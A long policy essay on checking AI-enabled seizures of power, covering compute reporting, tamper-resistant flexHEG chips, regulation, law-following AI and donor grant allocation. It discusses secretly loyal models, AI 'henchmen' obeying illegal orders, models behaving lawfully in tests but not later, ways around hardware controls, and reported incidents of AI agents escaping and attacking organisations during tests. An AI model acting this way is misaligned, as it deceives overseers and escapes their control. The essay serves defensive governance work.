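Sastry and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies, which rent out chips, should check who their largest customers are and report heavy use. A regulator would then have a source of information that the developer doesn't control. This works less well when the developer owns its data centres.

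These thresholds would miss most secret loyalties. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one processor and $200. Planting a loyalty that survives testing would probably cost more, but could still take far less computing power than a reportable training run.

Training reports are more useful against exclusive access, because a legislature could learn from them that one project was pulling ahead of the others. But a model's owner also gains power by running more copies of it, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't cover those copies.

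### How a company uses its own chips

A company could close this gap by filing regular reports on how much of its computing went to customers, training, research and internal work by AI agents, and who approved the largest jobs.

The accounts would have to be nearly complete, because a small gap could hide a large training run. Suppose a company has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cannot explain how it used 5% of them. At the speed and efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, those 5,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 11 weeks, enough for a training run that meets the European threshold.

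*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) explains why outsiders need to know how AI companies use their own systems internally. The most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, and may do much of the research on their successors. A company could then accumulate power without anyone outside noticing, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

They recommend that companies write down who may use internal systems and for what, create a board to oversee this, and describe each system to relevant government agencies before using it. In return, governments might offer companies energy and better security. The researchers also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public release. If courts accept that reading, regulators may already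 have some authority over internal use.

SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, these summaries could omit most preparations for a coup.

If only the executive branch sees the accounts, a president planning a coup will learn which companies have the chips he needs, and legislators won't. Companies could reduce this danger by sending the same accounts to a legislative committee. Even then, the accounts would probably leave out classified military work, where a leader would be most likely to build an openly loyal force.

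### Chips that prove or limit their own use

Manufacturers already sell hardware that restricts how its owners can use it. The forum post *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* gives two examples. Apple designs the iPhone to block apps from outside its App Store, and Nvidia has limited how fast some of its graphics processors can mine cryptocurrency.

American policy on AI chips has mostly concerned where they go. An export framework issued in January 2025 included strict security requirements for some foreign data centres, but the Commerce Department said in May that it would rescind the framework. The Chip Security Act, as introduced that month, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. In January 2026, the department began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. It had previously presumed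 it would refuse them.

None of these measures would restrain an American president or chief executive. Export controls may even help such a person by making it harder for anyone abroad to build a competing system.

A more ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that would sit between an AI chip and the rest of the world, with both sealed in one case. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

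According to Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the guarantee processor could read the AI chip's memory and instructions, monitor traffic to other chips, and count operations. It could also track electricity use, which is hard to fake without altering the hardware and so provides a check on the other readings.

During training, chips constantly pass intermediate results to one another. Each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to each result, recording how many operations had gone into it. The processors would combine these receipts into a single statement, for example that training a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without revealing anything else about the model. If the receipts from a whole data centre accounted for its full capacity, the owner could also prove that no secret training run had taken place there.

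Receipts could also include digital fingerprints of the training data. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty could then confirm that the files the company handed over were the ones it had used, though someone would still have to find the suspicious examples among them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the devices cannot show who really benefits from a computation, which is often what an investigator of a coup would most want to know.

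The same devices could enforce rules, such as blocking training above a certain size or letting a powerful model run only on approved chips with its safeguards switched on. A developer could get around some limits by building a large system out of several smaller models that looked unrelated. Petrie and colleagues also consider putting the devices in military drones to confirm which behavioural constraints the drones had. But they think it would be very difficult to stop an army from swapping out the chips in a conflict.

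### Who writes the rules, and what exists

Depending on the design, the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could set the rules. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, and an update could change who must approve the next one.

Owners might have to install an update every three months, or the chip would stop working. A regulator could also issue licences that expire. An expiring licence is more reliable than an order to stop, because the owner could block the order from reaching the chip but could not forge a renewal. But with three-month licences, a plotter who lost the regulator's approval might still have up to three months of computing left, which could be long enough for a coup.

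By April 2025, a prototype could measure a chip's power use in fine detail. Nvidia had also released an early version of confidential computing, which encrypts work on a chip and can prove what software the chip loaded. That version covered only a single server, and Nvidia didn't claim it could resist sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne think that replacing or reprogramming the card that connects a chip to the network could be a shortcut.

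Building the device into new chips would take much longer. They estimate that the new chips would displace the old ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. They think attackers working for a state could probably defeat the best protective cases available today. The hardware might therefore stop a chief executive but not the head of a government with a capable intelligence service.

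### What $4.1 million paid for

Donors have already put money into this check. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which coordinates grants for several donors, invited applications to build flexHEG components. Its *Application Announcement* (2024) asked for convincing prototypes within 12 months and offered to discuss bonuses for finishing early. It also required grantees to open-source most of their work, with exceptions for designs that attackers could defeat more easily if they studied them.

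The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $1 million and $4 million and recommended $4.1 million. Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist, provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). The fund's main round that year totaled $19.86 million, so this was a substantial commitment to one immature technology.

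Three companies received about three-quarters of the money. Earendil got $1.34 million for two projects, one on layers of security and the other on standards. Amodo Design got $1.23 million and TamperSec $461,000. The University of Southern California received $512,000, Oregon State University $271,000, and two universities in Massachusetts shared $233,000. The Center for AI Safety and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, received less than $30,000 each.

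This is a good example of a donor paying for a check that no company has much reason to build alone. But a prototype doesn't stop anyone from seizing power, so the grants will help only if chip makers adopt the designs and somebody sets sensible rules. The fund limited the round to technical work and projects that tested the assumptions behind it. It did not pay to set up the body that would approve the rules, although someone trying to seize power may find it easier to capture that body than to break into thousands of sealed cases.

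### A new lever of power

The main objection to compute governance is that it could create the danger it is supposed to prevent. Sastry and colleagues note that control over computing is now fairly widely distributed, although few companies make the chips. Giving a central authority more control could help it suppress dissent or let powerful companies use the state for their own ends. A head of state who could switch off AI chips could disable his opponents' systems just before seizing power while leaving his own running.

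Compute governance therefore needs its own discount. In the earlier model, obedience research raised the risk of a human seizure of power to 8%. Suppose that companies and governments each account for half of this. A government-run system of chip controls might cut companies' share from 4% to 2% but raise governments' share from 4% to 5%. The total risk would fall from 8% to 7%, a net blocking rate of 12.5%.

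A funder who ignored the new danger would have expected the total to fall to 6%, which is a blocking rate of 25%. The right discount on the check is therefore 50%. If the government's share rose to 6%, the check would have no benefit, and above 6% it would do harm.

One answer is to require approval from several parties for any use of the controls. Sastry and colleagues compare this to nuclear weapon locks that require more than one authorised person. For AI, they suggest dividing control among parties such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

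Suppose five keyholders each have an independent 10% chance of giving in to a usurper. If any one of them could change the rules, the usurper would have a 41% chance of success. Requiring three approvals would reduce that to about 0.9%, and requiring all five would reduce it to 0.001%. But if each keyholder also had a 10% chance of refusing an urgent security fix, requiring all five approvals would block the fix 41% of the time, so requiring three is a better compromise.

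That calculation fails if the keyholders aren't independent. If the president appoints three of the five, he may not need anyone else's help. The power to change the keyholders is also dangerous, because a usurper who captured a majority once could use it to keep that majority. Changes to the list of keyholders should therefore need more approvals than ordinary updates.

Spreading the keys among countries would make domestic capture harder, but few legislatures would let foreign governments switch off their country's data centres. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an agreement between states could be stable if the participants see winning a race for dominance as at most about 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. A would-be dictator may value winning far more than that.

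The early versions would probably be the most dangerous. Petrie and Aarne describe a relatively simple change to a chip's built-in software that would make the chip need occasional permission from its manufacturer or a regulator to keep running. This would be much quicker to introduce than the full design, but it could let a single organisation shut the chips down. A funder who supports it as a stopgap should insist from the start that more than one organisation share control over that permission.

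Sastry and colleagues also want the controls to exclude consumer devices and small-scale computing. They estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres. The exclusion would protect ordinary people's privacy but do less to prevent a concentration of power, because a usurper would need the high-end chips. If AI takes over much of the work in government and the economy, whoever controls those chips could have a great deal of power.

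Limiting what the authority can do with the chips would help more. A rule that applies to everyone, such as a cap on the size of training runs, is harder to use against a particular opponent than a licence that an official can refuse to renew. Petrie and colleagues also propose a "bill of rights", a minimum set of permitted uses that no authority could take away. For example, small clusters could keep working after their licences expired. However, the designers could not reliably correct mistakes in these protections later.

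Another safeguard is to verify compliance while revealing as little as possible. Petrie and colleagues point out that a device configured only to verify claims would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. The fund's announcement suggested that checks on the chip itself could make a central register of chips unnecessary. But in a later proposal, Petrie and colleagues say an international system would probably need such a register, as well as monitoring of chip factories, to catch secret data centres. The register could show the state where everyone's AI hardware is.

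Privacy protections can also shield people who are plotting a coup. A statement that a company has obeyed a list of rules doesn't cover abuses missing from the list, and nobody has written a precise rule that would identify a coup, so investigators would sometimes need the detailed receipts. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an inspector could read them in a controlled room and take nothing away. That would be a reasonable compromise if a court or an independent auditor could send the inspector, not just the executive branch.

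If these safeguards together held the rise in the government's share of the risk to 0.2 percentage points instead of one, the net blocking rate in the example would be 22.5%, and the discount would fall from 50% to 10%. Whether the hardware is a good investment could therefore depend on who holds the keys.

### Access for overseers and rivals

Restricting chips is one way to stop a small group from having AI that nobody else can match. Another is to give some of that AI to people who could resist the group. Legislators, courts and auditors could use it to examine complicated plans and look for attacks on their own systems. Rival companies and opposition parties could use it to avoid falling too far behind to catch up.

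Donors could pay for some of this directly, though computing is expensive. At the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues used for an H100 chip in early 2024, the $4.1 million that went to flexHEG research would rent 1,000 chips for about a month. An auditor could run many tests with that but couldn't compete with a company that has 100,000 chips.

Governments could provide access on a larger scale. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international AI laboratory, modelled on the European physics organisation CERN, that could share its systems with member countries. They warn that in the worst case an oppressive government could take over such a laboratory and monopolise the technology, so it would need the same protections as any other central authority.

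Wider access could also spread dangerous capabilities. The more organisations hold a model's weights, the more likely it is that someone will steal them, and a thief could then remove the safeguards. If each organisation had an independent 2% chance of a leak every year, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three organisations and 18% with ten. The first few recipients do the most to break a monopoly, so sharing the weights with a few well-chosen organisations may provide most of the benefit at much less risk.

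Most recipients don't need the weights, because they can send questions to a model that the developer hosts. But the developer can then cut them off in a crisis. Under the flexHEG proposal, a rival state would instead run the model on its own sealed chips. The rival could use the model privately, and the developer could not withdraw it. The chips would stop the rival from copying the model or removing its safeguards.

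This arrangement would be risky if the model were secretly loyal to the usurper, because a legislature or rival state that could only ask it questions might rely on its advice. Trusted auditors would therefore need to inspect the weights and training records before anyone else depended on the model.

Permanent access also conflicts with safety. Developers may discover only after release that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and they would then want to withdraw it quickly. But if they can withdraw it whenever they like, they can also do so just before a coup. A court or cross-party committee could instead hold the power to suspend access, and could restrict only the dangerous capability, leaving the rest of the model available.

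## Legal accountability

An audit report, an engineer's tip or a chip's record stops nobody unless someone, usually a court or a regulator, can act on it. The law restrains the people who control AI in three ways. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Regulation imposes duties in advance and backs them with fines or orders. Constitutional and criminal law limits what officials may do, whatever tools they use.

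### What a penalty can deter

A penalty deters when its expected cost is higher than the expected gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a company could save $20 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires. If the regulator has a 30% chance of noticing and would fine the company $100 million, the expected penalty is $30 million, so running the tests is cheaper. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty falls to $10 million, so skipping the tests is cheaper.

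Courts can punish someone who tries to seize a country only if he fails, because if he succeeds he will control them. The punishment is also limited. Suppose an executive with a fortune of $5 billion values ruling the country at $100 billion, and would count prison as a further loss of $10 billion. A court might award his victims $50 billion, but it could collect only the $5 billion he has. An engineer who helps him would get $5 million if the plot succeeds, and would count prison as a loss of $20 million.

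| | Chance that the plot succeeds | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does the penalty deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 10% | $10 billion | $13.5 billion | Yes |
| Executive | 20% | $20 billion | $12 billion | No |
| Engineer | 20% | $1 million | $16 million | Yes |

The executive has reason to go ahead once his chance of success passes about 13%, but the engineer has reason to refuse unless it is above 80%. These figures are invented, and real plotters may be too reckless to weigh the odds. Still, they suggest that criminal law restrains a usurper mainly by deterring the people whose help he needs.

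AI weakens the deterrent effect of legal punishment. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents don't fear being sued or imprisoned, and that this fear is one of the strongest reasons human officials obey the law. A leader with obedient AI is also more likely to succeed, so the same prison sentence deters him less. A president can weaken the deterrent further by promising his helpers pardons for federal crimes.

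The law can do the most while a plot to seize power is still being prepared, because the courts are still independent and a judge can order a company to hand over its training records or stop a training run. During the attempt, fines and lawsuits are too slow, but a quick ruling that an order is illegal gives soldiers, officials and suppliers a reason to refuse it. After a successful seizure, few legal remedies remain except foreign courts, or trials at home if the regime later falls.

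For this reason, a law against building secret loyalties into AI would probably help more than a longer sentence for treason. But regulators concentrate on systems already in use, when design choices are hard to reverse, according to a survey of AI governance cited in *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026).

### What Europe's regulator can do

The European Commission has some of the strongest formal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models before release, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion, far more than it would save by skipping a few tests. But an executive who expected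 to rule his own country could do without European customers, and the Commission cannot easily stop his company from using a model internally in California.

So far the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The office can fine a company for misleading answers, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers aren't good enough.

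The more important case concerns the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and attacks on three other organisations by Anthropic's Claude during tests. The Commission wrote to both companies in October. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that it later asked for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) notes that the Commission had not yet penalised either company.

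Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The incidents happened during the companies' own testing, and the Act exempts some research done before a product goes on sale. But Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them.

The answer matters for coups, because an executive would probably plant a secret loyalty in an internal model first. If the Commission can investigate what happens during testing, it has stronger grounds to ask about secret loyalties too. There are precedents in other industries. Stix and colleagues found that rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides restrict access and use inside the laboratory.

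Investigations can also take a long time. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that a draft procedure would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to ten years in total. The restarts would keep a company from escaping a fine by stalling, but a coup would be over long before such an investigation ended.

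The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove.

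Under these rules, people can be compensated when a faulty system injures them or damages their property or data, but not for losing the right to vote. An AI system that faithfully carries out a usurper's orders may not be legally defective. The directive may be most useful against a plot when a court hearing an ordinary injury claim orders a company to disclose records that reveal the plot.

### Duties and investigations in the United States

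Most American rules specifically for frontier developers come from the states. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework or fails to report a critical safety incident faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation. That would not deter the company in the earlier example from skipping $20 million worth of tests, even if the regulator were certain to notice.

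New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Both laws rely on companies' own reports (Faegre Drinker, 2026), while the Illinois law requires audits. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its AI law in May 2026 with a much narrower one covering decisions such as hiring, lending and housing.

The laws for frontier developers mainly cover accidents and catastrophic misuse. A secret loyalty would be most likely to break them if the company had lied about it. Lying to customers could also violate the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

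The inquiry would be relevant to power concentration if it examined companies' claims about who controls their models. If a company planted a hidden loyalty in its model and told customers it had none, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. But the agency is better placed to restrain a company executive than a president, who appoints its commissioners. In 2025, President Trump dismissed two of them without accusing them of misconduct.

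### When the government is the danger

American law already restrains officials who abuse their power. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. Officials who wilfully violate someone's constitutional rights commit a federal crime, and victims can sue state officials for damages.

The Supreme Court has sharply limited lawsuits against federal officials. Various immunities protect officials at every level, and when a victim wins, the government often pays the damages instead of the official. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the court ruled that presidents are immune from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. The dissenting justices feared that this would protect a president who ordered the military to assassinate a rival, though some lawyers think the ruling doesn't go that far.

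O'Keefe and colleagues give an example of how AI could remove even the protections that work. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. To punish him, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages.

Now suppose an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing. The prisoner can't sue the system, because it isn't a legal person. The medical staff aren't liable either, since the system deceived them. If the state can't be sued directly, nobody has to compensate him. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by its lawless AI agents, and remove the immunities that would block such suits.

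Rules for the armed forces have similar gaps. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the military to enforce the law at home, but the Insurrection Act gives the president broad exceptions. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. This is a sensible safeguard against malfunctions, but it doesn't stop a commander who wants to use a working weapon against his own country.

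A legislature could forbid the government from using AI agents in its most dangerous jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out but see problems with it. Citizens would lose the benefits of more efficient services, officials may need trusted AI to oversee other AI, and the country would face pressure from foreign rivals that use AI agents in these jobs.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Their own proposal is law-following AI, meaning systems designed to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the people they work for. They contrast it with what they call an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. A law-following system is otherwise just as loyal, but it won't break the law even if its principal would get away with it.

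In one of their examples, set in 2032, a president who is behind in the polls secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. AI henchmen would carry out the order, but law-following agents would refuse, as a human officer should, because the killing would be illegal even if the president could never be prosecuted for ordering it.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect AI to follow every law perfectly. They care most about the core of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules against injuring other people. Programmers wouldn't have to translate these laws into code, since current models can read and reason about legal texts with some reliability. The law would impose duties on the AI system without giving it any rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for precedents for such a status in existing law and asks whether law-following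 AI is technically feasible.

That question makes the proposal a form of alignment research. Nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably keep to limits that people set, including legal ones. A system might also obey the law in tests and break it later. An honest official who wants lawful AI therefore needs many of the same advances as a dictator who wants obedient AI. But a law-following system also acts as a check, because its limits apply to its controller too. It would refuse some of the orders that people would have refused before a usurper replaced them with machines.

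In the earlier model, obedience research raised the risk of a human seizure of power from 5% to 8%. If making the systems follow the law halved that rise without weakening the protection against AI takeover, the right discount would fall from 54% to about 27%. Law-following AI might be somewhat less safe, for example if a system misread the law and refused a legitimate order during an emergency. It would still be better than plain obedience if the risk of AI takeover stayed below about 16.4%, compared with 15% under plain obedience.

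Companies already use alignment methods to keep their AI systems from creating legal trouble for the companies and their customers. But they have less reason to build a system that would refuse illegal orders from their own chief executive, and some customers would prefer a system that would break the law for them. Grants for law-following AI are therefore less likely to pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

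*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that officials verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them government power. Suing afterwards would be a poor substitute because a capable system may hide what it did, the victim may be unable to prove what caused the harm, and the government may be immune from suit.

### Whose law, and who can retrain the system

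O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate basis for governing AI than the values of a few developers, because in a republic elected representatives make the laws and independent judges can strike them down. The argument is persuasive for countries with working courts and elections. In a dictatorship, however, law-following AI would enforce the dictator's laws, so a donor couldn't use the argument to justify exporting the same systems everywhere.

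A commenter on O'Keefe's earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, objects that an AI that follows human preferences will obey any law that is obviously a good idea in all circumstances anyway. That may be true if the AI serves everyone's preferences, but an AI that serves only its controller has no such reason to obey a law that gets in the controller's way.

Laws can also change. An elected leader who controls the legislature and the courts could legalise each step of a takeover, and a law-following system would go along with it. Developers could tie the system to the constitution as it stood on a certain date, but then it would also resist legitimate reforms, which is the same drawback that static alignment has. As a compromise, developers might have military systems accept changes to the most important limits on power only after a delay and a court ruling. That would slow a leader down, but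 it wouldn't stop one who could wait and had already packed the court.

In a constitutional crisis, people may honestly disagree about what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues see it as an advantage that the law, unlike ethics, has an accepted way to settle disputes. But a coup may be over before a court can rule. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development, that military AI could follow its best interpretation of the law or stay out of the crisis and leave it to human soldiers.

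If the AI systems stayed out, a secretly loyal minority of them could win, as in Davidson's scenario. It would be safer for the systems to refuse new orders to use force at home while continuing to defend the courts and the legislature from attack. But somebody would have to write that rule before a crisis, and in a dispute both sides might claim to be defending the legislature.

The most serious weakness of law-following AI is that the people who control a system can usually retrain it. If the system is corrigible, it will accept even retraining meant to make it a henchman. If it resists, it may also resist people trying to fix a dangerous mistake. Law-following AI therefore can't replace the other checks. Independent auditors would need to test the version in use, and no single person should be able to approve a change to which laws it follows. The tamper-resistant chips described earlier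 could help by blocking any version the auditors hadn't approved.

### What a donor can buy

A donor could support a group such as Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* describes LASST as the first impact-litigation nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of technologies such as AI. Impact litigation means bringing or joining court cases to change how the law works for everyone.

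In the summer of 2026, LASST and 28 other organisations and scholars filed a brief in *xAI v. Bonta*. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law that requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. A lower court refused to block the law during the case, and the brief asks the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

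A general summary of training data would be very unlikely to reveal a secret loyalty, and the law covers only models available to the public. The case could still matter for power concentration, because xAI argues that the law violates its right to free speech. If that argument succeeded, companies could try the same argument against other disclosure requirements, including ones that would help expose a plot.

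Other groups bring cases about people harmed by chatbots. In 2024, Tech Justice Law filed the first wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google, as it explains in *Ensuring AI Safety*. The Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* says the center has helped launch cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google. Such cases can establish when AI counts as a product and when its makers are liable. They have little direct connection to coups, so a donor worried about coups should favour cases about disclosure, internal use or government immunity.

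Those cases need suitable facts and a client with the right to sue, which may take years to appear. Meanwhile, a small team could draft a ban on secret loyalties, or a bill that lets people sue the government over its AI agents, and have it ready when legislators become interested. Donors can also pay for the research behind such bills. In August 2025, more than forty scholars met for three days to work on law-following AI, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

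Courts and regulators also need people who understand the technology. A donor can pay an expert to explain to a judge what training examples do, although the judge may trust the expert less if one side pays. Placing engineers with regulators, as suggested earlier for California, avoids that problem. Several nonprofits and researchers have asked the EU to develop its own ability to check companies' claims about test results and how much computing power they use, because the strictest duties still rely on what the companies declare.

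None of this makes a regulator willing to act. Suppose evidence of one plot in five reaches a regulator in time, and the regulator understands 40% of that evidence and acts on half of what it understands. It would then block 4% of plots. If technical staff doubled the share of evidence it understood, it would block 8%. In the earlier model, that gain of 4 percentage points would justify spending a tenth of the research budget. But if political pressure limited the regulator to acting on a tenth of what it understood, the same staff would raise the share of plots blocked by only 0.8 points, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

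Lawmakers can reduce this dependence on regulators by letting others enforce the law in court. In December 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. People and organisations can go directly to court to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). If a ban on secret loyalties came with the same right, a donor-funded group could bring a case that regulators had ignored out of fear or favouritism. The group would still need a judge willing to rule against powerful people, and officials willing to enforce the ruling.

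## Who pays for the checks, and whether earmarked money stays put

Donors already pay for several of the checks described so far, including whistleblower advice, court cases and research on tamper-resistant chips. A donor who wants to pair obedience research with checks can set money aside for them, but the people who allocate that money may spend it on something else. The closest real test is the 2025 grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, on his giving. The fund asked one group of evaluators to give special attention to concentrations of authority, and later published what that group gave each recipient.

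### How the fund divides its money

The round had three tracks, each with its own evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders. The Main Track had six, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had three each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) explains that the fund created those two tracks in 2024 because a search for consensus can neglect values that people associate with the political left or right. The Freedom Track looks for ways to avoid concentrations of authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, so it comes closest to an earmark for checks on the people who control AI. The Fairness Track looks for ways AI could help people who have little power.

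Recommenders estimate the marginal utility of a grant to each applicant, meaning how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant has already received. For example, a recommender might value the first $100,000 for an auditor at 10 points per dollar and the second $100,000 at 5, because the auditor can't hire quickly enough to use the extra money as well. She might value the first $100,000 for an alignment laboratory at 8 and the second at 7. If she had $300,000 to give, the auditor would get $100,000 and the laboratory $200,000.

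Tallinn similarly estimates how useful it would be to let each recommender direct more of his money, and he can adjust the final amounts. A simulated recommender, which averages everyone's estimates, also directs a share of the money. The method favours grants that at least one recommender strongly wants over grants that everyone mildly likes. It sets no minimum for any kind of work, and recommenders on every track can support any eligible applicant.

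### Where the Freedom money went

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports a total of $34.33 million. The split between tracks was very different from what the fund had expected and from the year before (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024).

| Recommenders | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
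|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $3–10 million | $11.78 million | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | $1–3 million | $3.29 million | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | $1–3 million | $2.26 million | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Simulated average | none given | $1.69 million | none given | $3.58 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund normally distributes more than it estimates. In the first half of 2023, it distributed $21 million after estimating $10 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. But the Freedom recommenders' share of the money rose from 17% to 41% in one year, while the Fairness recommenders' share fell from 12% to 5%.

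The fund warns against reading this as a huge increase in money for preventing concentrations of power, because recommenders "crossed track boundaries substantially". For example, the Freedom recommenders' second-largest recommendation was $1 million for Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS), which supports AI alignment research. They also recommended $689,000 for the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group.

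The next table assigns each grant to one category by the recipient's main work, to estimate what the Freedom money funded. "Obedience research" includes all technical alignment research and the training of people to do it, although some of that research has little to do with obedience. "Direct checks" covers groups that test models from outside, rate or watch AI companies, help whistleblowers, work on legal cases or report on AI. "AI policy" covers think tanks, campaigns and research on rules for AI. "Other" covers everything else, such as forecasting, biosecurity and recipients whose work was hard to identify. The classification is approximate and not the fund's own.

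| Category | Whole round | Share | Freedom recommenders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience research | $6.2 million | 18% | $3.1 million | 22% |
| Direct checks | $3.6 million | 11% | $1.2 million | 9% |
| AI policy | $13.3 million | 39% | $6.5 million | 47% |
| Other | $11.2 million | 33% | $3.1 million | 22% |

The Freedom recommenders spent a larger share of their money on obedience research than the rest of the round did (22% vs. 15%) and a smaller share on direct checks (9% vs. 12%). But they spent more on policy, some of which could lead to checks later.

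The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the hardest recipient to classify. It got $1.6 million, nearly all from the Freedom recommenders. It did alignment research for many years but now mostly argues for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, so it counts as policy here. Counting it as obedience research would raise that category's share to 23% of the whole round and 34% of the Freedom money.

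The figure for direct checks is also a high estimate, because the largest recipient it includes, Palisade Research, mostly demonstrates what AI systems can do and says little about who commands them. AI Lab Watch, the whistleblower group OAISIS, and two legal groups (LASST and the Legal Safety Lab) do more to restrain the companies' leaders. These four groups together got $873,000, or about 2.5% of the round. The Freedom recommenders gave nothing to LASST and $6,000 to Forethought, the institute that published *AI-enabled coups*. Other donors may already have met these groups' needs, and the Main Track did support LASST.

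An outside breakdown, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), estimates that about $29.4 million of the round went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. It used a similar method of reviewing recipients' websites, but it doesn't separate alignment research from checks.

This doesn't mean the Freedom recommenders misused the money. Someone who expects AI to escape human control may sincerely think alignment research does more for freedom than any auditor could. But if an earmark only specifies who decides, that person will spend the money according to their own beliefs, so a donor who wants to pay for checks has to define the earmark by what the money buys.

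Even that may not be enough. If a donor who already gives $3 million a year to checks announces a $3 million fund for them and stops the old grants, the checks get no more money. Money can also shift within a recipient. Tallinn's grants were for general support, so an organisation that does both alignment research and auditing could spend its grant on either.

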